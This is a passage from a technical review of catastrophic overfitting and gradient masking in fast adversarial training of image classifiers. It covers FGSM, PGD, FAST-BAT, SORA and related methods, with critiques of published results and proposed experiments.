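He and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that detects the signal. In the first layer of a collapsed ResNet-18, they removed the channel, out of 64, whose output varied most. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while accuracy on the original images changed by only 0.4 points. In a network that had not collapsed, removing the channel chosen in the same way lowered accuracy under FGSM by 2.6 points. The removed channel's weights responded to fine detail in the collapsed network, much like the edge-detecting filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found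 in their tiny network. This experiment does not favour either explanation, because removing a filter that makes the loss more curved would have the same effect as removing one that detects a label. When they trained the network further after removing the channel, robustness returned for some epochs and then collapsed again.

At 16/255, training eventually collapsed even when He and colleagues ran seven steps of PGD and then took the usual full FGSM step from the resulting point. PGD training also collapsed when each step was 12/255 or larger, regardless of the number of steps. In both cases, a single large signed step contributes most of the final perturbation. This fits the view that the model learns to recognise the attack's pattern, but large steps are also the most likely to overshoot on a curved loss.

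### Collapse from planted features

If the training data help to cause the collapse, changing the data should bring it on. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tested this by adding a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, one pattern per class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y),$$

where every entry of $v(y)$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $\beta$ sets the strength. They then ran FGSM training at 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which the unmodified data cause no collapse.

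When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\varepsilon$, the network ignored the patterns and trained normally. When $\beta$ was much larger, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification. But when $\beta$ was close to $\varepsilon$, robust accuracy fell to zero. Results were similar with other datasets, a larger network and patterns in random directions.

A two-class example suggests why the middle range is difficult. One class carries the pattern $v$ and the other $-v$, and the model averages $v_i \tilde{x}_i$ over all pixels and chooses the class by the sign. With $\beta = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 6$, in units of 1/255, the pattern adds 8 to the score of an image in the first class and the attacker can subtract 6, which leaves 2 and a correct answer. But if the photograph itself resembles the other pattern and contributes $-5$, the score is 3 without an attack, which is still correct,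 and $-3$ with one, which is wrong. To be robust on such an image, the model has to use the pattern and the content of the photograph together.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues checked which information each network used by testing it on images without patterns and on images with the patterns of the wrong class. The network trained normally used only the patterns, while the PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the photographs. The FGSM-trained network also used both at first, but relied on the patterns alone after the collapse, around epoch 8. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports a related loss in a model trained on images without planted patterns. After the collapse, that model almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

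Combining the two kinds of information seems to require a more curved loss. The team measured curvature as the largest second derivative of the loss in any input direction, averaged over 100 training images. Curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training, then levelled off under PGD but surged under FGSM, where it ended about 100 times higher. When the team first removed everything resembling the patterns from each photograph, the contribution of $-5$ in the example could no longer occur. Curvature stayed low, and no setting produced a collapse.

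This experiment can explain why the curvature rises even if no training step is directed at misleading the attack. Learning robust features makes the loss more curved, until FGSM eventually stops working. Without an effective attack to train against, the network returns to features that are easy to learn but not robust. The evidence comes mostly from artificial patterns, but the curvature changed in the same way on unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

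The planted patterns differ from the signal that He and colleagues describe. The patterns are in the data, and after the collapse the FGSM perturbations stopped resembling them and became fine-grained noise. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call these perturbations meaningless. They may be meaningless to a person but still encode a label for the network, since the dominant channel in the network of He and colleagues also responds to fine detail. Removing fine detail from the CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy after FGSM training at 8/255 from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% that PGD training reached on the same filtered images. At 16/255 the filter made no difference, so fine detail cannot be the only cause.

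### The collapse as a backdoor

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and labels them with a chosen class. The model then assigns that class to any image containing the trigger. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* treats catastrophic overfitting as a weak version of this, in which the FGSM perturbation acts as the trigger for the image's own class.

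The paper tests for a trigger shared by all images of a class. Its method keeps a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and adds a penalty for perturbations that resemble that average. Random-start training at 16/255 ended with 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty, but stayed stable and ended at 14.8% with it. The paper presents this as confirmation that the trigger exists.

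However, the penalty as printed would contribute nothing to gradient descent. It depends on the current parameters only through the sign of the input gradient, because the paper explicitly treats the running average as a constant, and the derivative of the sign is zero almost everywhere. The code may use the input gradient itself instead of its sign, or some other substitute, but the formula alone cannot account for the improvement.

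Other measurements in the paper also fit poorly with a strong shared trigger. Perturbations for different classes were clearly separate in a stable model but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. Within a class, FGSM perturbations resembled each other less than PGD perturbations did. The paper responds that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation. The random-label test by He and colleagues does not require a shared trigger, because the network could embed the label differently in every image.

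The remedies borrowed from backdoor research are more persuasive. When random-start training collapsed, one epoch on unperturbed images restored it, and all three runs ended stable, with about 15% accuracy under AutoAttack. Retraining only the first layers did not work. A penalty on weights far from their layer's average size prevented the collapse, but an ordinary penalty on all large weights did not. The first penalty also helped when class patterns were deliberately planted in the training images. With patterns at 4/255, it raised accuracy on clean images from 17.5% under ordinary training to 86.7%. With patterns at 8/255, accuracy with the penalty reached only 46.6%.

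These results connect the collapse with unusually large weights, which could respond to a trigger or make the loss more curved. They also show that a collapsed network can recover quickly. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) similarly found that a few batches of PGD training restored the network whenever plain FGSM training collapsed. It attributes the success of random starts to this kind of recovery, not to avoiding the collapse altogether.

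### The course of a collapse

Most studies measure robustness once per epoch, which makes the collapse look sudden. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded it in much finer detail. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, following the procedure that Pan and Yao (2026) set up in *FastAT Benchmark* to compare more than twenty fast training methods. Three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21.

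Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights $w$ and a running average $\bar{w}$, which training updates after each batch:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w.$$

In the 100 batches after the last robust checkpoint, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. A trainer who watched only the second figure would have seen an improvement. The cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Checkpoints taken every 25 batches showed that the drop in robustness took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch.

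In finer measurements on three runs, the cosine similarity declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Pan smoothed these curves, which may stretch the decline, and in the run with paired checkpoints the similarity was still 0.82 at the last checkpoint that was still robust. The length of the decline is therefore uncertain, but FGSM matches the stronger attack less closely before the model loses its robustness.

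Of the validation images that the model initially classified correctly under attack, 16% became permanently vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images on which the correct class had always led by a small margin. In a second, independent run, images became vulnerable in a partly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

After the collapse, the masking defeats weak iterative attacks as well as the attack used in training. The model kept 86% accuracy under three-step PGD with steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD broke it. An evaluator who tried only a few small steps would have missed the masking.

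### Drift along a flat path

Pan's explanation is that the weights drift in directions that the training loss barely registers. To test this, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones,

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. Six of the twelve pairs of weights came from after the collapse. Along those paths, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69 to 77% of its starting value, mostly beyond $\alpha = 0.6$, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level. The collapsed end did not have a lower training loss than the averaged end.

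Pan concludes that nothing pulls the weights back. Gradient descent changes the weights only where the loss has a slope, so along a flat direction they can drift with the random noise of the batches. In this view, the model has drifted off a plateau in the loss rather than found a better minimum.

One reason to doubt that the flat path shows nothing in training pushed the model towards collapse is that the path starts from averaged weights. Averaging improves a network by itself. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5%. The collapse could have lowered the training loss relative to the current weights just before it, and a comparison with the averaged weights would not reveal this.

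Another is the scale of the loss. The benchmark uses label smoothing, which trains the model towards less than full confidence in the correct class. With a smoothing factor of 0.4 and ten classes, the usual target is 0.64 for the correct class and 0.04 for each of the others. The lowest possible loss is then

$$-0.64\ln 0.64 - 9 \times 0.04 \ln 0.04 \approx 1.44,$$

while a uniform guess over the ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If the loss is around 1.9, a variation of 7.5% in either direction covers a third of the range between a perfect fit and a guess. That isn't a negligible change.

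The most important doubt concerns the sign function. Pan recomputed the attack along the path, so the measurement combined the direct term with the jumps caused by flipped gradient signs. Gradient descent responds only to the direct term, which could be substantial even when the total is flat, because the jumps could cancel it. Measuring the direct term alone would require holding the perturbation fixed at each point and computing the slope of the loss along the path.

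Pan also argues that the running average removes the drift. In an informal derivation, Pan assumes that the drift has no persistent direction and claims that its squared size grows in proportion to the number of batches $T$, while the squared size of its average shrinks as $1/T$. These two rates describe different processes. If each batch adds an independent random step with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared displacement after $T$ batches is $\sigma^2 T$, and that of the plain average over those batches also grows, to about $\sigma^2 T/3$. The average shrinks only if the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, in which case they do not drift away.

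The averaged weights stayed robust through the collapse, with 44 to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD. This is unsurprising over 100 batches, because the new weights contribute only $1 - 0.9995^{100} \approx 5\%$ of the average. The benchmark's other runs are better evidence. The current weights collapsed in 11 CIFAR-10 runs, but the averaged weights collapsed in only four of these, 6 to 24 epochs later. The average has a memory of about 2,000 batches, or five epochs, so slow averaging alone does not easily explain these cases.

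### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan used this observation to design a remedy in which the trainer measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch. If accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value so far, the trainer replaces the current weights with the average and continues. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, the largest drop was 6.5 points, while the first abnormal epoch of every collapse showed a drop of at least 9.6 points.

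The resets are used with a stronger one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and the perturbed image. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs of this method collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack without resets, while none of four collapsed with them. The next table gives the mean accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, including results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, two harder collections of small images.

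| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Best earlier fast method | 50.1 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5 | 27.2 | 20.5 |

In this table, resets occurred in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and never on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. Repetitions of the run that needed a reset provide better evidence. Resetting at epoch 18, without looking at the validation accuracy, gave 50.0%. Raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the first reset by one epoch, by which time the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

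The method fails for plain FGSM training. Resets gave 38.3%, close to the 37.3% in the table, which already benefits from averaged weights and from choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. A continuous pull towards the average gave 0.0%. According to Pan, the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction and moves the average too, so the trainer keeps resetting to weights that are also getting worse. With no limit on resets, the trainer reset 68 times in 100 epochs.

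This failure is a problem for the explanation as well as the remedy. Pan's detailed measurements of the drift come from plain FGSM training, where the drift is not random. A flat training loss does not explain why the drift has a persistent direction. The penalty in Pan's stronger method may remove whatever causes that direction. Random drift could then explain that method's occasional collapses, but not the regular collapses of plain FGSM training.

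A reset also happens only if the collapse is detected. In one run without resets, accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images stayed at 59.2% to the end, so it would not have triggered a reset, even though AutoAttack accuracy on the test images was 7.6%.

### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Many of the findings fit all the explanations. A curved loss, a readable perturbation and a drift out of the robust region would each produce high accuracy under FGSM and almost none under PGD. The curvature account, too, predicts the declining agreement between FGSM and PGD directions, and Pan's measurements show when the decline happens but don't identify its cause.

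He and colleagues made FGSM work again by removing one channel, but this did not make the network robust. Pan found that the damage was spread widely through the network. Restoring the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. These findings are compatible, because a small part of the network may be enough to defeat FGSM, while the robust features that then disappear are spread over many layers.

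The random-label test distinguishes a readable signal from mere misdirection. Running it on checkpoints as closely spaced as Pan's would show whether the model starts to follow the random label before or after the FGSM and PGD directions diverge. If the model follows the label first, the signal could be the cause of the collapse. He and colleagues' coarser curves suggest that it does so only after the directions diverge, which would make the signal a later stage of a collapse that curvature began.

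If the weights drift randomly because of noise, larger batches should delay the collapse, since they make the training gradient less noisy. Batch size should matter much less if the gradient pushes the weights. In the planted-feature experiments, changing only the images determined whether training collapsed, which is evidence against noise as the whole explanation. Drift could still move the weights the last part of the way to collapse once the loss has become curved.

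None of these explanations relies on the missing derivative of the sign function. The sign could still matter because it turns even a faint, fine-grained pattern in the gradient into a full-strength perturbation, which would make a label easier to read. But a collapse does not require this amplification. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also induced one with perturbations limited by their overall length, where the attack does not take the sign of the gradient.

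## Does restoring the missing derivative prevent masking?

If one-step training masks gradients because the sign function's derivative is zero, then training that includes the attacker's response should avoid masking. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed such a method, FAST-BAT, in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*. At a large perturbation budget, it was more robust than the other fast methods they tested. But FAST-BAT also uses a different attack, and their side experiments suggest the attack matters more than the derivative.

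### One-step training as a two-level problem

In bi-level optimisation, one optimisation problem contains another. Here the trainer chooses the parameters at the upper level, and the attacker chooses a perturbation for those parameters at the lower level:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta, x+\delta^*(\theta)), \qquad \delta^*(\theta) = \text{the solution of the attacker's problem.}$$

If the attacker maximises $L$ exactly, this is the usual worst-case objective. But the attacker may also solve a simpler problem, and Zhang and colleagues found the one that corresponds to one-step training with a random start. Let $z$ be the starting perturbation and $g_i(z)$ the input gradient's entry for pixel $i$ at $x+z$. The attacker solves

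$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_i (\delta_i - z_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i(z)) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\delta_i - z_i)^2 .$$

The first sum grows as the pixels move in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the quadratic term penalises long moves. The problem separates by pixel, and the best move for each is $\mathrm{sign}(g_i(z))/\lambda$, clipped to the budget. This is a one-step attack with step size $1/\lambda$.

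Because $z$ is random and the attack uses the sign function, the response term is zero and only the direct term remains, as in ordinary one-step training. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any gradient method can have strong theoretical guarantees for a problem containing the sign function.

### Replacing the sign with the gradient

FAST-BAT puts the raw gradient where the sign was and keeps the quadratic term:

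$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_i (\delta_i - z_i)\,g_i(z) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\delta_i - z_i)^2 .$$

The solution is $\delta_i^* = z_i + g_i(z)/\lambda$, again clipped. It now varies with the parameters, so the attacker's response is no longer zero everywhere. Zhang and colleagues derived it from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of a constrained problem by which limits it has reached:

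$$\frac{d\delta_i^*}{d\theta} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\dfrac{dg_i}{d\theta} & \text{if pixel } i \text{ is strictly inside its limits,}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if it is at a limit.}\end{cases}$$

At a budget of 16/255 they set $1/\lambda$ to 2500/255, or about 9.8. Starting from $z = 0$, a pixel with a gradient entry of 0.002 moves by 5/255, and its perturbation changes 9.8 times as fast as the gradient entry. A pixel with an entry of 0.01 would move by 25/255, but clipping holds it at 16/255, so its perturbation doesn't change when the entry changes slightly.

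The derivation assumes that the loss has no curvature in the pixels. The attacker's problem as written does not need this assumption, because the gradient at $z$ does not change with $\delta$. Curvature matters a lot in a collapse, but a version that included the second derivatives was hardly more robust and took about a third longer per epoch.

Training then subtracts both terms:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \alpha_1\,(\text{direct term}) - \alpha_2\,(\text{response term}).$$

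The true gradient of the loss requires $\alpha_2 = \alpha_1$. Zhang and colleagues instead set $\alpha_2/\lambda = 0.1\,\alpha_1$, which gives the response term about one hundredth of its true weight at 16/255 and about half of that at 8/255. They use a separate rate to control the error in estimating the term from a small batch of images.

By default, $z$ comes from an earlier raw-gradient step rather than being random, so FAST-BAT's attack takes two gradient steps. The formula treats $z$ as a constant, so it includes the response of only the second step.

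The response term is zero when the attacker maximises the training loss exactly. This follows from Zhang and colleagues' own equations and agrees with Danskin's theorem, although they argue in an appendix that the term generally still matters because the budget limits the perturbation. FAST-BAT has a nonzero response term because its attack generally stops while the loss is still changing with the free pixels.

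### Results at a large budget

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for training and testing at 16/255, averaged over ten runs. The PGD attack used 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 44.15 | 21.83 | 12.49 | 23.1 |
| One step with gradient alignment | 58.29 | 26.01 | 17.97 | 75.3 |
| Two-step PGD | 68.04 | 24.30 | 15.40 | not given |
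| FAST-BAT | 68.16 | 27.69 | 18.79 | 61.4 |

FAST-BAT is slightly more robust than gradient alignment and almost 10 points more accurate on clean images. PGD training with seven steps reached 22.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but took 121.5 minutes in total, compared with 20.5 for FAST-BAT.

The gain is probably real robustness, since it also appears under AutoAttack. At 8/255, the FAST-BAT model correctly classified 78 to 80% of adversarial examples transferred from ordinary networks, but only 48.7% of those that PGD computed on the model itself. If the model's gradients were misleading, the PGD attack would probably be weaker than the transfer attacks.

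Zhang and colleagues selected the most robust checkpoint from each run, so the table shows less about collapse than it may seem to. When they tested without this selection, the robustness of random-start training fell sharply at budgets above 8/255, while that of FAST-BAT and two-step PGD did not. At 8/255, where random-start training was still stable, FAST-BAT was already ahead by 45.2% to 41.9% under AutoAttack, so part of its advantage does not come from preventing collapse.

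### The attack or the derivative

Two-step PGD takes the gradient's sign at both steps and omits the response term, yet it also resisted collapse in these experiments. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported that it collapsed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to starting the attack from the original image instead of a random point. De Jorge and colleagues also saw two-step training collapse at larger budgets, so its resistance depends on the set-up. FAST-BAT's lead of 3.4 points over two-step PGD could come from the raw gradient, the response term, the choice of step size or some combination.

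An experiment on the starting perturbation is more informative. Every run in the next table used the raw gradient and included the response term, again at 16/255.

| Starting perturbation | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One raw-gradient step | 68.16 | 27.69 |
| Random point in the box | 43.42 | 21.25 |
| Random corner of the box | 62.19 | 16.5 |
| One signed step of half the budget | 75.30 | 19.42 |

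When FAST-BAT starts from a random point, it takes only one gradient step, and Zhang and colleagues report that it suffered catastrophic overfitting. Its accuracies were almost the same as those of ordinary one-step training from a random point, which were 44.15% and 21.83%, so removing the sign and adding the response term made almost no difference there. The large gain came with a better starting point, which required a second gradient. Using a signed first step also requires a second gradient but gave poor results, so the number of steps cannot fully explain the gain.

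This is fairly strong evidence that FAST-BAT's response term doesn't prevent collapse by itself, but weak evidence about a response term at full weight.

The sensitivity tests don't help separate the two changes. In one, Zhang and colleagues varied the attack's step size and adjusted $\alpha_2$ to match. In another, they varied $\alpha_2$, but three of the four PGD accuracies are identical to those in the step-size test, which suggests that the step size changed there as well. Neither test includes a run with $\alpha_2 = 0$, which would have shown what the response term contributes.

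### Smooth attacks with the response ignored

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, tested a family of smoother attacks while training on the direct term alone. The attacks limit the $p$-norm of the perturbation, $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, to $\varepsilon$. For $p = 2$ this is the perturbation's ordinary length, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest change to any one pixel. For a linear loss the best perturbation is

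$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\lVert g\rVert_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

where $\lVert g\rVert_q$ is the $q$-norm of the gradient. At $p = 2$ the attack follows the gradient itself, and in the limit of large $p$ it becomes FGSM. For any finite $p$ the perturbation shrinks to zero as its gradient entry does, so it no longer jumps when the entry changes sign.

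On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with $p$ of 32 or more collapsed, though later than FGSM training. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed with $p$ of 16 or more. With $p$ at 2 or 4, training was stable, but accuracy under PGD was only 20 to 40%.

The collapse at $p = 32$ is weak evidence that a continuous attack can still lead to collapse, because at that value the attack is barely distinguishable from one that uses the gradient's sign. A pixel whose gradient entry is a thousandth the size of another's still moves 80% as far. The printed algorithm also adds a small constant to the size of every entry for numerical stability, which makes the attack jump again when an entry changes sign. With the constant used on ImageNet, $10^{-12}$, and a gradient norm of 1, a pixel at $p = 32$ would switch between about $-0.4\varepsilon$ and $+0.4\varepsilon$.

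The stable runs are just as hard to interpret, because a low $p$ makes the attack much weaker. At $p = 4$, a CIFAR-10 perturbation is at most $7.4\varepsilon$ long, compared with $55.4\varepsilon$ for FGSM. Training may have been stable because the perturbations were short.

Mehouachi and Jabari's final method chooses $p$ separately for each image. It uses a participation ratio, $(\lVert g\rVert_1/\lVert g\rVert_2)^2$, to measure how many pixels contribute to the gradient. If 100 entries have equal size and the rest are zero, the ratio is 100. The ratio fell sharply when FGSM training collapsed, so the method lowers $p$ when a few pixels dominate the gradient. Training with this method ran for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 without collapsing. On ImageNet at 6/255, its accuracy under PGD was 19.8%, compared with 0.08% for FGSM training and 17.1% for N-FGSM. The method achieved these results without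 a response term, so the term isn't necessary for avoiding collapse.

### SORA keeps the sign

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) is a second-order method, but its second derivatives measure the loss's curvature with respect to the pixels, not how the attack changes with the parameters. It attacks in the direction of the gradient's sign, uses the curvature only to set the step size, and treats the perturbation as a constant in training.

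Suppose the attack takes a step of size $\alpha$ along the signs of the gradient $g$, and the gradient at the end is $g'$. The slope of the loss in the direction of the step has changed from $\sum_i |g_i|$ to $\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,g'_i$. Let $r$ be the second slope divided by the first. If the slope keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at a distance of $\alpha/(1-r)$. SORA replaces the numerator with a constant:

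$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-r}\right),$$

and uses the maximum, $2\varepsilon$, if $r$ is 1 or more. With a budget of 8/255 the maximum is 16/255. A value of $r = 0.9$ gives the maximum step, $r = 0.5$ gives about 10/255, and $r = 0$ gives about 5/255. The extra gradient costs almost nothing, because ordinary training already computes most of it when it updates the parameters. SORA averages $r$ over past batches and applies the result to the next one. Each pixel then takes a random step between zero and $\alpha^*$, from a random starting point.

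The step size is varied because a collapsed model can resist perturbations of one size but not another. After FGSM training at 8/255, accuracy was high on FGSM examples at 6/255 but much lower on those at 2/255. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting.

SORA's clearest gains were on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, FGSM training scored 0.4%, N-FGSM 1.9% and SORA 35.5%. Without the rule for the step size, SORA's accuracy there under 10-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10, however, the rule set the step to its maximum for almost all of training, so the random starts and random step sizes presumably accounted for most of SORA's gains on that dataset, much as noise does in N-FGSM.

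SORA therefore shows that training with a signed attack can also produce robustness on a harder dataset while ignoring the response. It doesn't rule out that including the response would also help.

### Differentiating through the attack's steps

Another way to include the response is to unroll the attack, that is, to treat its steps as part of the model's computation and differentiate through all of them. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) did this for language models. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and anticipates how a follower will react, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had wanted the model to anticipate its adversary.

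Their method, SALT, perturbs the numerical representations of words. It starts from random noise and takes a few raw-gradient steps, though one or two were enough. Each new perturbation depends on the parameters through both the current gradient and the previous perturbation, so the derivative accumulates from step to step. SALT trains the model to give similar outputs with and without the perturbation.

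The closest comparison is with SMART, an earlier method that uses similar perturbations but leaves out the response. On German–English translation, SALT scored 36.8 and SMART 35.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, SALT averaged 84.5 and SMART 83.8. SMART also updates the parameters differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the response.

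These scores measure accuracy on ordinary text, which SALT was designed to improve. SALT also scored higher on a set of examples that people wrote to fool language models, 49.3% to 47.8% on the development set. Neither evaluation tests for gradient masking.

Masking could explain some of the findings. SALT reached a lower training loss than SMART, and its translations stayed good as the perturbation limit rose from 0.01 to 0.5, while SMART's got steadily worse. Zuo and colleagues conclude that SALT can withstand stronger perturbations. But a higher limit does not guarantee a stronger attack if training has made the gradients less useful to the attacker. Testing SALT on perturbations computed with another model would help show whether it withstands stronger attacks or masks its gradients.

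A weaker attack may be fine when the goal is accuracy on clean data, which is a different requirement from security against a determined attacker. Zuo and colleagues wanted to avoid perturbations so strong that the model could no longer fit the data. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) applies the same idea to groups of agents that learn by trial and error, and reports a better fit to the training data and better performance in lightly perturbed environments.

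### How a smooth attacker can reward masking

On the earlier toy loss, training with a steep $\tanh$ attack ended with the attack switched off. A weaker smooth attack shows more clearly what the response term contributes. The loss is $L = \theta x + x^2 + 0.5x^3$, the original input is $x = 0$, and the attacker may move $x$ anywhere between $-1$ and $1$. The input gradient is $\theta$. Suppose the attack moves $x$ by half of it, $\delta = 0.5\theta$. The training loss becomes

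$$\tilde L(\theta) = \theta(0.5\theta) + (0.5\theta)^2 + 0.5(0.5\theta)^3 = 0.75\theta^2 + 0.0625\theta^3 .$$

For $\theta$ between $-2$ and $2$, where the attack stays within the budget, the minimum is 0 at $\theta = 0$.

| $\theta$ | Attack moves $x$ to | Training loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.180 | 1.0 |
| −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.066 | 1.2 |
| −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.007 | 1.4 |
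| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

When training starts from the most robust value, $\theta = -0.5$, the training loss falls to zero while the worst-case loss rises from 1.0 to 1.5, and by the end the attack has no effect.

The two parts of the gradient are

$$\text{direct term} = 0.5\theta, \qquad \text{response term} = \theta + 0.1875\theta^2 .$$

At $\theta = -0.5$ the response term is about $-0.45$ and the other term is $-0.25$, so the response term supplies nearly two thirds of the push towards the masked model. Training without it would also end at $\theta = 0$, but more slowly. The underlying fault is the weak attack, and restoring the derivative makes the problem worse.

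Something similar can happen in a network. Take a raw-gradient attack that starts at the original image and reaches no limits, so that $\delta_i = g_i/\lambda$. If the loss is nearly linear, the response term equals the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_i g_i^2$$

with respect to the parameters. Including the response therefore penalises large input gradients. This makes the model more robust as long as the loss stays nearly linear. But if the loss is curved, training can shrink the gradient at the original image and leave a high loss elsewhere in the box.

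If every perturbation had the same length, training would gain nothing by shrinking the gradient, but it could still turn the gradient in a direction that is useless to the attack, as in the masked networks of Tramèr and colleagues. The response term, unlike the direct term, encourages this because it lowers the training loss by changing the perturbation the attack produces. If the training objective has a masked minimum, a more accurate gradient may lead training there faster.

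FAST-BAT did not show gradient masking, judging by its AutoAttack results. Its attack computes a second gradient at a point away from the original image, and its response term has very little weight. Either of these could have prevented masking.

### An experiment that would settle it

A clean test would compare signed and smooth attacks, each with the response included and with it ignored. The attacks would have to be equally strong, which the 2014 trial of smooth attacks did not ensure. Attacks with the same budget can still differ in strength. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared seven-step attacks on networks that others had already made robust, with the step size tuned for each attack. On one CIFAR-10 network at 16/255, accuracy was 14.2% under ordinary PGD, 19.1% when the raw gradient replaced the sign, and 13.4% when the raw-gradient attack kept an unclipped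 running total and clipped only the perturbation that the network received.

That last attack would suit the smooth half of the experiment, since it is strong and doesn't use the sign function. But its strength still limits how much response there is to include, because a pixel that stays clipped has zero response. In a test at 8/255, about 71% of the attack's pixels were at their limits after seven steps.

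For the signed attack, the true response is zero almost everywhere, so including it exactly would change nothing. The trainer could instead keep the sign when making the perturbation but replace the sign's derivative with that of a smooth curve, such as $\tanh$, when computing the response. This would show whether an artificial derivative helps when the perturbation stays the same.

The attacks could be matched by adjusting them until they reach the same average loss on a fixed set of saved networks. Their settings should then stay fixed during training, because retuning an attack whenever it weakened would hide the effect the experiment is meant to measure. All four versions also need the same number of gradient steps, the same starting points and several random seeds. Each needs AutoAttack results from both the end of training and the best checkpoint.

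If the missing response causes masking, the two versions that ignore it should collapse at smaller budgets than the two that include it. If the sign's jumps cause masking, both signed versions should do worse. If the outcome depends on the quality of the attack, all four should collapse at similar budgets, and including the response might even cause an earlier collapse.

A first step that needs much less compute would be to run FAST-BAT with $\alpha_2$ at zero, at its usual $0.01\,\alpha_1$ and at the full $\alpha_1$, with the same attack each time. Pan and Yao's benchmark would be convenient for this, although it does not yet include FAST-BAT.

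## Do non-differentiable defences protect a model?

In the cases so far, the sign function in the training attack had no useful derivative, but the model had usable gradients. Some defences instead put a step without a useful derivative in the model, so that the attacker lacks a gradient. Most of these defences stopped the standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

### The case for discrete steps

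Designers of these defences claim that a discrete step removes small perturbations. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.5, moving a pixel from 0.43 to 0.46 does not change the network's input. They also claim that the rounded model is flat almost everywhere, so an attacker has no gradient to follow.

The claim about removal is true for some data. Suppose an image contains only black and white pixels, with values 0 and 1, and the defence rounds each value to the nearer of the two. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot move any of them past 0.5, so the network receives the original image. MNIST digits are close to this case, except for the grey pixels along their edges.

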